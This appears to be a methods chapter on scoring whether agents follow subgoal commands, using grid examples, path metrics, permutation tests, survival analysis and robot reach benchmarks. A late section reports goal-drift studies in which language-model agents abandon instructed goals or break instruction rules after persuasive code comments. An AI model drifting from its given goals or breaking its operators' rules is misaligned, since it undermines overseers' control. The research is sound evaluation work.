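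The Hausdorff distance treats each path as a set of places and ignores the order of visits. The *Fréchet distance* takes order into account. If two walkers, one on each path, are joined by a leash and can wait but not go back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. *Dynamic time warping* (DTW) matches the two paths in the same way, but adds up the distances between matched points instead of taking the largest. *Edit distance* is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of moves into the other.

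The table compares four runs with the default path along row 5.

| Run | Hausdorff | Fréchet | DTW | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along row 5 to (5,5), up to (5,8) and back | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Along row 5 to (5,5), down to (5,2) and back | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Up one row at the start, down at the end | 1 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Along row 5 to (9,5), back to the start, then to (10,5) | 0 | 5 | 41 | 18 |

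The Hausdorff distance doesn't distinguish the last run from the default path, although the run takes 28 steps instead of 10. The third run is never more than one row from the default path, but it stays one row away for the whole journey, so its DTW is higher than that of a trip to B. DTW also grows while an agent stands still. If the agent in the first run got stuck on (5,8) for another 100 steps, its DTW would rise from 9 to 309 and the first two columns wouldn't change. Edit distance ignores geometry, so the third run scores low because it differs by just two moves. Edit distance is the easiest of the four to adapt to agents that have no map, since an experimenter can compare two lists of tool calls in the same way.

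For a subgoal test, Hausdorff and Fréchet distances are suited to measuring how far the agent strayed from its default path, while DTW is suited to measuring how much of the run it spent away from that path. None of the four measures distinguishes a trip to B from a trip of the same distance in the opposite direction.

### Where the agent spends its time

At the visitation level, the experimenter pools many runs and compares how often the agent occupies each state. If v₁(s) and v₀(s) are the shares of time spent in state s with and without the command, their total variation is

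D = ½ Σₛ |v₁(s) − v₀(s)|

The default path covers 11 squares, counting both ends, and the agent spends 1/11 of its time on each. The run to B and back has 17 entries, five of them off row 5 and two at (5,5). Only the off-row squares and (5,5) have a larger share of the time than on the default path. The increases are 5/17 in total for the off-row squares and 2/17 − 1/11 for (5,5), and D is their sum, 0.32.

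If the two maps record the share of runs that visit each square, instead of the share of time spent there, the difference between them at any square is the excess compliance for a subgoal at that square. An experimenter who commands B can then see everywhere else the command sent the agent.

Pooling discards the link between one part of a run and the next. For example, a building might have a single room with an upper and a lower door on both its left and right sides. In baseline runs, the agent uses both upper doors half the time and both lower doors the other half. Under the command, it enters by an upper door and leaves by a lower one, or the reverse, equally often. It still uses each door in half of the runs, so D is zero even though every route has changed.

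### The noise floor

Two baseline runs can differ, so a difference between a commanded run and a baseline run may not come from the command. The *noise floor* is the divergence between baseline runs that differ only in their random seeds.

For example, suppose an agent walks along row 5 in 80 per cent of baseline runs and along row 6 in the other 20 per cent. The Hausdorff distance between two baseline runs is 1 if they take different rows and 0 otherwise, so the average is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A run along row 5 that detours to B and back is 3 from the row 5 baseline runs and 2 from the row 6 ones. Its average distance is 2.8, far above the floor of 0.32.

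The average is not a safe cut-off, though. A commanded run along row 6 is 0.8 from the baseline runs on average, more than twice the floor, but one baseline run in five takes exactly the same path. The experimenter should check how many baseline runs are at least as unusual as the commanded run. With 100 baseline runs and one commanded run, this means calculating each run's average distance from the other 100. If the command has no effect, the chance that the commanded run has the highest average of all 101 is at most about 1 per cent.

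A *permutation test* does this for a whole group of runs.

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of runs, commanded and baseline together.
2. Take the average distance between runs from different groups, and subtract the average distance between runs from the same group.
3. Shuffle the labels "commanded" and "baseline" among the runs and calculate the same figure again. Repeat this thousands of times, or go through every possible relabelling if there are few runs.
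4. The p-value is the share of relabellings, including the real one, that give a figure at least as large as the real one.

There are 252 ways to label five of ten runs as commanded and the other five as baseline. If all five commanded runs go to B and all five baseline runs stay on rows 5 and 6, only the real labelling and the one that swaps the two groups give the largest figure, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs of each kind, there are only 20 labellings, so the p-value can't go below 0.10 however large the difference is.

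The shuffling has to match the experiment's design. If the runs have several different starting states, the experimenter should shuffle labels only among runs with the same start. If each commanded run shares a seed with a baseline run, the experimenter should swap labels only within those pairs. Sharing a seed also makes paired runs more alike than two baseline runs with different seeds, so a comparison with the noise floor should measure both distances between runs with different seeds. The experimenter should also choose the distance measure before the test, because trying all four and reporting the largest effect raises the chance of a false positive.

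Each level of measurement needs its own noise floor. At the visitation level, the floor is the difference between two batches of baseline runs, each as large as the commanded batch. At the action level, it comes from sampling error in the estimated probabilities. If an agent ignores the command and acts with the baseline probabilities from the first-move example, two samples of 32 actions will differ by a total variation of about 0.08 on average, even though the true total variation is 0.

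A policy that can't respond to commands makes a useful negative control. Hossain and colleagues measured how far their steered policies shifted when the goal changed, and got values from 0.39 to 0.77 in four environments. The unsteered policy, which has no goal input, scored exactly zero in all four. Any other figure would have meant a fault in the measurement, such as comparing the two goals in different states. They interpret the zeros as evidence that the other shifts are not noise in the evaluation, but they present the analysis only as a diagnostic. The check is little help in estimating randomness between runs, because this kind of evaluation scores each policy's average action, so an experimenter still needs repeated baseline runs.

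### Divergence without compliance

A shift above the noise floor shows that the command affected the agent, but it may only have confused it. Hossain and colleagues' largest shift, 0.77, was in a hopping task, where the best of their steering methods beat the unsteered policy by 55 and 110 points on two goals but scored 878 points below it on the third. Chen and colleagues explain that high mutual information can be misleading because different instructions can push a robot towards different wrong actions, or an instruction can make it settle confidently on a single wrong action.

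An experimenter can require three things before counting a run as compliance: the agent meets the subgoal, its path departs from the default by more than the noise floor, and the departure points towards the subgoal. Each condition rules out runs that the other two would accept.

| Run | Meets subgoal | Exceeds noise floor | Heads for subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to visit A, walks along row 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
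| Told to visit B, climbs to (5,7) and turns back | No | Yes | Yes |
| Told to visit B, wanders the grid and happens to cross it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Told to visit B, goes there and back | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The experimenter should set the first run aside as uninformative. The second is a near miss, which needs a scoring rule of its own.

One way to measure the third condition is to divide the fall in distance to the subgoal by the number of steps taken, counting from the square where the agent leaves the default path to the square where it first gets closest to the subgoal. An agent that leaves row 5 at (5,5) and climbs straight to B gets three steps closer in three steps, so it scores 1. A wandering agent might leave at (0,5), go down to row 2, right to column 9, up to row 8 and left to B. It starts 8 steps from B and takes 22 to get there, so it scores 0.36, and a cut-off of 0.5 would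 reject it. The distances have to be shortest routes, not straight lines, because an obedient agent may need to move away from the subgoal to get around a wall.

Some wandering agents will head straight for B by luck, so the rule doesn't replace the direction test, which reverses or swaps the command. Baseline runs can also pass all three conditions. For instance, some of GPT-OSS-20B's unprompted trips to the useless key were presumably direct. The experimenter should therefore also apply the rule to the baseline runs, as if they had received the command, and subtract their pass rate from the commanded runs' pass rate.

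### Following a route or just reaching the end

Researchers who build agents to follow written directions through buildings ran into this problem in the late 2010s. Their standard benchmark was Room-to-Room, which has 21,567 English instructions for 7,189 routes in 90 buildings (*Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models*, 2025). An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the end of the route. The routes are short, averaging four to six moves between viewpoints (*Vision-Language Navigation*, 2021), and each is the shortest path from start to finish.

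An agent that works out the destination and walks straight there therefore follows the described route exactly, whether or not it has used the rest of the description. In the grid's terms, every landmark along the way is a subgoal A. Measuring the path instead of the endpoint doesn't show whether the agent used the rest of the description, because its path matches the route either way.

*Stay on the Path* (Jain et al., 2019) changed both the routes and the score. It joined existing short routes end to end into longer ones, creating a dataset called Room-for-Room. A joined route no longer has to be the shortest way from start to finish, so an agent that heads straight for the end can miss much of what the instructions describe. The point where two routes join acts as a subgoal that may require a detour. On these routes, agents rewarded for staying on the path did better than agents rewarded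 for reaching the goal.

Their score, *coverage weighted by length score* (CLS), multiplies two parts. For a reference route R, an agent's path P and a tolerance k, the first part is the *path coverage*:

PC = average over points r in R of exp(−distance from r to P / k)

The second is a length score, which compares the length of the agent's path with E, the length expected for that much coverage:

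LS = E / (E + |E − length of P|), where E = PC × length of R

CLS ignores the order in which the agent covers the route. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) introduced a score that respects it, *normalised dynamic time warping*:

nDTW = exp(−DTW(R, P) / (|R| × k))

Here |R| is the number of points in the reference route. Dividing by it keeps routes from scoring low just because they are long. A related score, SDTW, equals nDTW if the agent finishes close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise. In the paper's tests, human judges preferred nDTW to the other metrics, and agents performed better when it was used as their reward.

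These scores compare a path with the instructed route, so on their own they don't control for the default path. In the grid, for example, we can score a deaf agent that walks straight along row 5 against the reference route, the 16-step trip to B and back. An agent that follows the reference route exactly scores 1 on every metric.

| Tolerance k | Deaf agent's nDTW | Deaf agent's SDTW | Deaf agent's CLS |
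|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 3 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

This agent gets a high nDTW of 0.84 without responding to the instructions at all, because most of the route coincides with its default path and, with a tolerance of 3, the trip to B counts as a small error. As with a reach rate, the experimenter corrects for this by scoring the baseline runs against the reference route, then measuring how much of the gap between that score and a perfect score the commanded runs close. With k = 3, an agent with an nDTW of 0.90 has closed a little over a third of the gap between 0.84 and 1.

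Published scores also need to be compared with the score of an agent that knows only the destination. On Room-for-Room, *Evolving Graphical Planner* (2020) lists an earlier agent, trained to stay on the path, with a CLS of 34.6, an nDTW of 30.4 and an SDTW of 12.6 out of 100, and reports improvements of 7.0, 5.0 and 4.9 points over competing agents. The improvements compare agents on the same routes, but the CLS of 34.6 is harder to interpret without a destination-only score.

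*Room-Across-Room* (2020) built indirect routes by choosing a sequence of rooms and then taking the shortest path that visits them in order, instead of joining short routes. *PRET* (2024) notes that the resulting routes are not the shortest possible. *Room-Across-Room* also varied route lengths widely, up to 40 metres, so that an agent couldn't do well just by learning the usual length. The dataset has 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu.

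*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still includes the path scores nDTW and SDTW among its metrics. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) includes success weighted by edit distance, which compares the agent's moves with an expert's. Like the other metrics, it gives credit to an agent that ignores its instructions wherever the expert's route and the default path overlap.

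## Scoring partial and temporary detours

An agent can respond to a subgoal command in four ways. It can head for the subgoal but stop short, reach it and leave at once, stay there as long as commanded, or go there only after finishing its terminal task. A *partial detour* is a departure from the default path that stops short of the subgoal. A *temporary detour* is a departure that the agent abandons to return to its default path, whether or not it reached the subgoal.

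### How the wording changes the score

The command determines which of these responses count as compliance. The table shows scores for four runs in the 11 by 11 grid, with subgoal B at (5,8) and the terminal goal at (10,5).

| Run | "Pass through B" | "Stay at B for three steps" | "Visit B before (10,5)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs to (5,7) and turns back | No | No | No |
| Touches B and leaves at once | Yes | No | Yes |
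| Stays at B for three steps, then goes to (10,5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goes to (10,5), then to B, and stops there | Yes | Yes | No |

If the simulation ends when the agent reaches its terminal goal, an agent that postponed the subgoal looks the same as one that ignored it. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to let the simulation continue past that point and give baseline runs the same extra time.

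Each wording also has its own default reach rate. For robots that move a cube to a goal, *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) separates *transient success*, where the cube is at the goal at any time during the run, from success at the end of the run. It notes that a pushed cube is much more likely to pass through the goal by accident than to settle there. In the grid, a deaf agent on row 5 always passes through subgoal A at (5,5) but never waits there. Changing the command from "pass through A" to "wait at A for three steps" therefore lowers p0 from 1 to 0, which makes A a usable subgoal without moving it.

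A holding rule needs both a tolerance and a duration. In *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025), a robot's fingertips and wrists must stay within an average of 15 centimetres of their goal positions for 10 consecutive time steps, or about a second. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) instead checks the state at the end of the run. This works for a task like putting down an object, but not for a subgoal along the way, because an agent that followed it will have moved on by then.

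### Credit for getting closer

The simplest graded score compares how close the agent gets to the subgoal with and without the command. If m0 is the closest distance in the baseline run and m1 the closest distance in the commanded run, the *baseline-adjusted approach* is

(m0 − m1) / m0

A score of 0 means the agent got no closer than it does by default, and 1 means it reached the subgoal. For B, m0 is 3, because the default path along row 5 passes through (5,5).

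| Commanded run | m1 | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches B | 0 | 1 |
| Climbs from (5,5) to (5,7) and turns back | 1 | 0.67 |
| Climbs from (3,5) to (3,7), comes straight back to row 5 and goes on | 3 | 0 |
| Drops to row 2 at the start and crosses there | 6 | −1 |
| Never leaves the start | 8 | −1.67 |

The run to (3,7) scores 0 even though the agent left the default path by two rows and headed for B. The agent turned back three steps from B, and the default path gets equally close. The direction measure from the previous section detects this run, because the agent got two steps closer to B in the two steps after it left row 5. An approach of 0 is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored the command.

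Negative scores mean that the agent stayed farther from the subgoal than it does by default. The agent may have been avoiding B, but the last run in the table scores lowest because the agent never moved. An experimenter should look at the paths before interpreting a negative score.

Replacing negative scores with 0 gives credit to agents that ignore commands. For example, the agent that walks along row 5 in 80 per cent of baseline runs and along row 6 in the rest has an average m0 of 2.8. If it ignores the command, its row 6 runs score 0.29 and its row 5 runs score −0.07, so its average over all runs is 0. Setting the negative scores to 0 raises that average to 0.06.

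The formula fails when m0 is 0, because the agent can't get any closer to a place it already visits. A small m0 also limits partial credit. If m0 is 1, no partial credit is possible, because the only possible scores in the grid are 1, 0 and negative numbers.

Because m1 is the closest distance over the whole run, an agent that wanders longer has more chances to lower it. To correct for this, the experimenter can give a reversed command and use the closest distance under that command in place of m0.

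### When the agent leaves and when it returns

Distance alone doesn't show when an agent gave up, so an experimenter can also record the steps on which the agent leaves the default path and returns to it, and the share of the run it spends on the detour.

| Run | Leaves | Returns | Share of steps on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along row 5 to (5,5), up to (5,7) and back | Step 6 | Step 9 | 4 of 14 (29%) |
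| Along row 5 to (5,5), up to B and back | Step 6 | Step 11 | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Up one row at the start, down at the end | Step 1 | Step 12 | 12 of 12 (100%) |

The last run has the largest share but never gets closer to B than two steps, so these measures complement the distance. A late departure doesn't necessarily show reluctance, since an agent sent to B loses nothing by staying on row 5 for five steps. Returning is a sign of giving up only if the agent hasn't yet done what the command required. If the default path varies, the experimenter can define "away" as being on squares that few baseline runs visit, and count a return only if the agent stays off those squares for several steps.

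Some agents will still be away when the run hits its step limit, so their return times are unknown. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and use *Kaplan-Meier survival curves* to deal with it. Whenever an agent returns, the curve drops by the share of agents returning at that time, out of those still away and under observation.

Suppose three agents return after 2, 4 and 8 steps away, while the step limit cuts off two others after 5 and 10 steps away. After 2 steps the curve is at 4/5, or 0.8. After 4 steps it is at 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. Only two agents are left at 8 steps, so it falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3, meaning an estimated 30 per cent of agents would still be away after 8 steps. Leaving out the two unfinished runs would have given 0 per cent, and treating them as returns would have given 20 per cent.

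The area under the curve is the average time away up to a chosen limit, here 6.6 steps out of 10. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this average, called the *restricted mean survival time*, with a limit of 20 steps to compare how many steps language-model agents take before making a claim that ends their run. It also models the chance that an agent makes the claim at each step, given that it hasn't yet done so. An experimenter could include the subgoal command as a variable in such a model to estimate how much the command changes the odds of a visit at each step.

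A survival curve for the time until the agent first visits the subgoal needs to account for why some runs end without a visit. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, treats a timeout as an unfinished observation, since the robot might have succeeded with more time. But if the robot drops an object out of reach, *PhAIL* gives that operation an infinite completion time, because more time wouldn't help.

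In a subgoal test, a run that ends at the terminal goal without visiting the subgoal needs to be given an infinite time to reach the subgoal. Suppose 40 of 100 runs end at the terminal goal on step 10 without visiting subgoal B, and 30 of the other 60 visit B on step 15. The agent visited B in 30 per cent of runs, but treating the 40 as unfinished observations would give 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent.

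### A graded score for "before"

*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for stating conditions on how something changes over time. It can turn a command such as "reach the subgoal g before the terminal goal G" into a graded score called *robustness*. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as roughly how far one could alter a path before changing whether it meets the condition. Robustness is positive if the path meets the condition and negative if it doesn't.

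For a basic condition f(x) ≥ c, the robustness is f(x) − c. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) explains how to combine conditions. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. The operator "until" expresses order, so "reach g before G" becomes "not at G until at g". This requires the agent to be at g at some time and to stay off G until then.

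In the grid, we can count the agent as being at a square if it is within half a step of it. Being at g then has robustness 0.5 − d(x, g), and not being at G has robustness d(x, G) − 0.5. The score for the whole path is

ρ = maxₜ min { 0.5 − d(xₜ, g), minₛ≤ₜ [d(xₛ, G) − 0.5] }

In the run that climbs to (5,7) and turns back, the agent is one step from B on step 7, so the first term is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. By then, the closest it has been to the terminal goal is five steps, so the second term is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The lower of these is −0.5, and no other time step gives a higher value, so ρ is −0.5.

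| Run | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Walks along row 5 to (10,5) | −2.5 |
| Climbs to (5,7), turns back and goes to (10,5) | −0.5 |
| Visits B, then goes to (10,5) | +0.5 |
| Goes to (10,5), then to B | −0.5 |

Subtracting the baseline from the near miss gives −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2, the same two steps by which m1 fell short of m0. The logic adds a check on order. The last run's approach score would be a perfect 1 even though it visited the two places in the wrong order.

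If an agent reaches the terminal goal first and then turns back to visit the subgoal, its robustness is no worse than that of the near miss. The path is only slightly wrong geometrically, because the agent would have met the condition by turning round one square earlier. But this agent put its own task first, so the experimenter should report the order of the visits separately.

The same method can score "stay at B for three steps" by taking the lowest value over the three steps. An agent that touches B and leaves at once scores −0.5, and so does one that stands at (5,7) for three steps without touching B. Their scores match because the minimum depends only on the step when the agent is farthest from B, and both agents are one step away then. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions alternative versions of robustness, including one based on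 averages. To add a deadline, an experimenter can use a version of "until" with a time interval, as in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026).

### First contact and completion

A robot can choose the right object and then fail to finish the task, so Fang and colleagues scored touching the target separately from success in LIBERO-CF. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a narrower rule in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. A run counts as a *reach* if the requested object is the nearest object or fixture when the robot's gripper command first changes from open to closed. For tasks without grasping, such as opening a drawer, they use the first contact instead.

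Task success is scored separately from reach, so a robot that first closes on the wrong object can still recover and succeed. With targets 20 to 30 centimetres from their usual place, π0.5 had a reach rate of 55.0 per cent and a success rate of 57.5 per cent.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the six vision-language-action models first closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 runs, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

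In 14 of those 42 runs, the swap had put the object where the robot had learned to pick up other objects, so the arm might have gone there out of habit. Zhang and colleagues therefore also give a conservative count of 28 to correct for the default path. They kept all 200 runs in the denominator, so the rate fell from 21 to 14 per cent. Leaving out all 80 runs of the two affected tasks would have given 28 out of 120, or 23 per cent.

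Another test kept the scene unchanged but requested a different object. OpenVLA-OFT went to the location used in the scene's original task every time. In 197 of 200 runs, π0 went to where the newly requested object had been during training, even though the object was now elsewhere. The new instruction changed π0's destination, but only to another location from training, so an experimenter who measured departure from the usual path without checking which object the robot reached could mistake this for compliance.

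The table gives reach and success rates in per cent for three suites of tasks with moved objects. The last row adds *pathway-separated guidance*, Zhang and colleagues' method for making π0.5 rely more on where it sees the named object and less on where that object used to be.

| Policy | Object: reach / success | Goal: reach / success | Spatial: reach / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2 / 0.6 | 29.6 / 0.0 | 85.4 / 27.6 |
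| SmolVLA | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.8 / 0.0 | 88.8 / 0.0 |
| π0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 22.8 / 14.0 | 90.0 / 8.4 |
| π0.5 | 22.0 / 16.6 | 75.8 / 33.2 | 90.0 / 45.2 |
| π0.5 with guidance | 52.6 / 40.8 | 87.0 / 40.8 | 90.0 / 52.4 |

On the Spatial tasks, SmolVLA went for the right object in 88.8 per cent of runs but never finished the task, so its success rate alone would make it look completely unresponsive. In six of the 20 Goal and Spatial tasks, no method that Zhang and colleagues tested ever succeeded, but in five of those six, π0.5 reached the target first in 60 to 100 per cent of runs. Success rates on those tasks can't distinguish a robot that follows instructions from one that ignores them.

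A reach rate that is already high without guidance can't rise much, even when guidance improves success. For targets less than 20 centimetres from their usual place, π0.5 had a reach rate of 100 per cent with and without guidance, but guidance raised its success rate from 47.5 to 85.0 per cent.

High reach rates also need a baseline. The models π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all had a reach rate of 90.0 per cent on the Spatial tasks, although their success rates ranged from 8.4 to 45.2 per cent. This may mean that the scenes determine which object the robot goes for, whatever the instruction.

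First contact can also be an accident. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded the first object a robot touched with a force of at least 0.1 newtons. In 21 runs, the robot touched a wrong object first and still completed the task. In 15 of these, the object moved less than 5 centimetres, so the robot had probably just brushed against it.

Li and colleagues therefore also recorded *commitment*, meaning the first object the robot moved by at least 5 centimetres. On six picking tasks, 47 of 210 runs failed after the robot touched the right object first, and 39 failed after it moved the right object first. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) sets a stricter standard for contact, which has to transmit the force the task needs. Turning a bottle cap counts as effective contact, but the robot succeeds only if it unscrews the cap fully and lifts it off. The benchmark uses contact to interpret failures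 and doesn't count it as success.

### Language-model agents that comply and then revert

Researchers who study *goal drift* test whether language-model agents stick to the goals in their instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. In some experiments, the instructions set a lasting goal of reducing emissions but told the model to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. Pursuing profit is a commanded detour, although the lasting goal comes from a prompt rather than training.

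Arike and colleagues scored what happened over the ten steps after the detour should have ended. If φₑ is the share of the available budget that the model put into low-emission stocks in that period, and φ_b is the share in a baseline run without the detour, the drift score is

drift through actions = max(0, φ_b − φₑ)

A model that invests 80 per cent in low-emission stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent after the detour scores 0.20. A separate score for inaction compares how much of the portfolio is still in high-emission stocks at the end. After a detour without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost no drift through actions, but its drift through inaction grew with the length of the detour because it bought low-emission stocks without selling enough of its high-emission ones.

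Arike and colleagues scored only how each model returned from the detour. They used prompting and resampling to make sure that each model ended the detour with over 95 per cent of its portfolio in profit-oriented stocks, so the results don't show how readily a model takes a detour on command.

They also set negative differences between paired runs to 0 before averaging, which can inflate drift scores in the same way as the approach scores in the grid. This did not affect the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score for actions was 0 in all 240 runs with a detour.

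The action score is cumulative, so a model can't fully recover from a slow start. Suppose it has the same budget at each of the ten steps and buys only high-emission stocks for five, then only low-emission stocks for five. It has fully changed course, but against a baseline of 1 its score is still 0.5. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, instead score the portfolio at each step:

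driftₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total budget

Here "aligned" and "misaligned" are the amounts invested in stocks that fit the goal and in stocks that conflict with it. The score returns to 0 once the model has moved everything into aligned stocks, which makes it better for detecting temporary departures. But Menon and colleagues don't subtract a baseline, and a model that holds neither kind of stock scores 0.5.

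The wording of the command also affected their results. GPT-5-mini did not follow the goal perfectly when the prompt was somewhat ambiguous about stocks it already held. It followed the goal consistently when the prompt stated that it had to use its whole budget, including those stocks. Some of the apparent drift was therefore a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the system goal partway through and used an all-or-nothing rule. They counted a model as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the old one was above 0.8 over the last ten steps. A model that switched completely on the third of those steps would average exactly 0.8 and fail. They justify the rule by noting that models almost always followed one goal or the other, so the exact threshold matters little.

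*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in random order and checked after each one whether the agent had broken a rule in its instructions. Some runs added comments to the code that argued against the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency over security and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate reached 100 per cent by the ninth request. An average over all 12 requests would not show that the model had complied at first.

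Saebo and colleagues plot runs without the comments alongside these results, but don't subtract them. The comparison matters because, with a rule that favoured convenience over security, violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increased over time even without the pressure of the comments. A language model that checked for deliberate violations did not confirm that these were deliberate, so the agents may have just failed to follow the rule.

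These baseline runs isolate the effect of the comments, because the rule is present in both conditions. To measure the effect of the rule, an experimenter would also need runs without it, which would show what the agent does by default.

### Reporting graded and all-or-nothing scores

The two kinds of score are more closely related than they may seem. The agent in the earlier example walks along row 5 in 80 per cent of baseline runs and row 6 in 20 per cent. When told to visit B, it reaches B in 20 runs out of 100, climbs to (5,7) and turns back in 40, and follows its usual mix of rows in the other 40. The table gives its excess compliance under four definitions of reaching B.

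| What counts as reaching B | p0 | p1 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being on B | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coming within 1 step | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coming within 2 steps | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Coming within 3 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The excesses add up to 1.28, which is exactly how much the command lowers the average closest distance, from 2.8 steps to 1.52. Dividing by 2.8 gives an average approach of 0.46. In a grid, the graded score is therefore a sum of all-or-nothing scores at every tolerance, so reporting the whole table gives readers both kinds of score.

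Either score alone can mislead. An agent that climbs to (5,7) in every run has an excess of 0 at B, although its average approach is 0.67. An agent that reaches B in two-thirds of runs and ignores the command in the rest has the same average approach, so only the all-or-nothing score distinguishes the two.

Partial credit can also reward behaviour unrelated to the subgoal. Lee's agent would have earned some because it was drawn to a key near its subgoal, and the deaf agent earned an nDTW of 0.84 for a route it hadn't followed. The problem also affects commands with several parts. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a CALVIN benchmark score that counts how many subtasks a robot completes in order before its first mistake. A deaf agent told to visit A and then B would score 1 out of 2, because A lies on its default path.

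A strict scoring rule can also make counterbalancing more demanding. Li and colleagues replayed each starting state once for each object the robot could choose, naming a different object each time, and gave credit only if the robot followed every instruction. The ten policies in their main analysis passed 3.9 per cent of starting states, compared with 16 per cent expected from random choice and 88 per cent for an agent based on GPT-6. When each scene had only one instruction, the policies succeeded 77.0 per cent of the time in a scene where the robot was told to choose the smaller block, which they preferred anyway.

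Before the commanded runs, the experimenter should write down:

- the tolerance, holding time and order of visits that the command requires;
- the step limit, and whether a run continues after the agent reaches its terminal goal;
- how to treat runs that end early, and how to handle negative scores;
- which graded score to report, and which all-or-nothing score is the main result.

In the example above, an experimenter who chose the tolerance after seeing the runs could raise the excess compliance from 0.20 to 0.60 by counting every run that came within one step of B.
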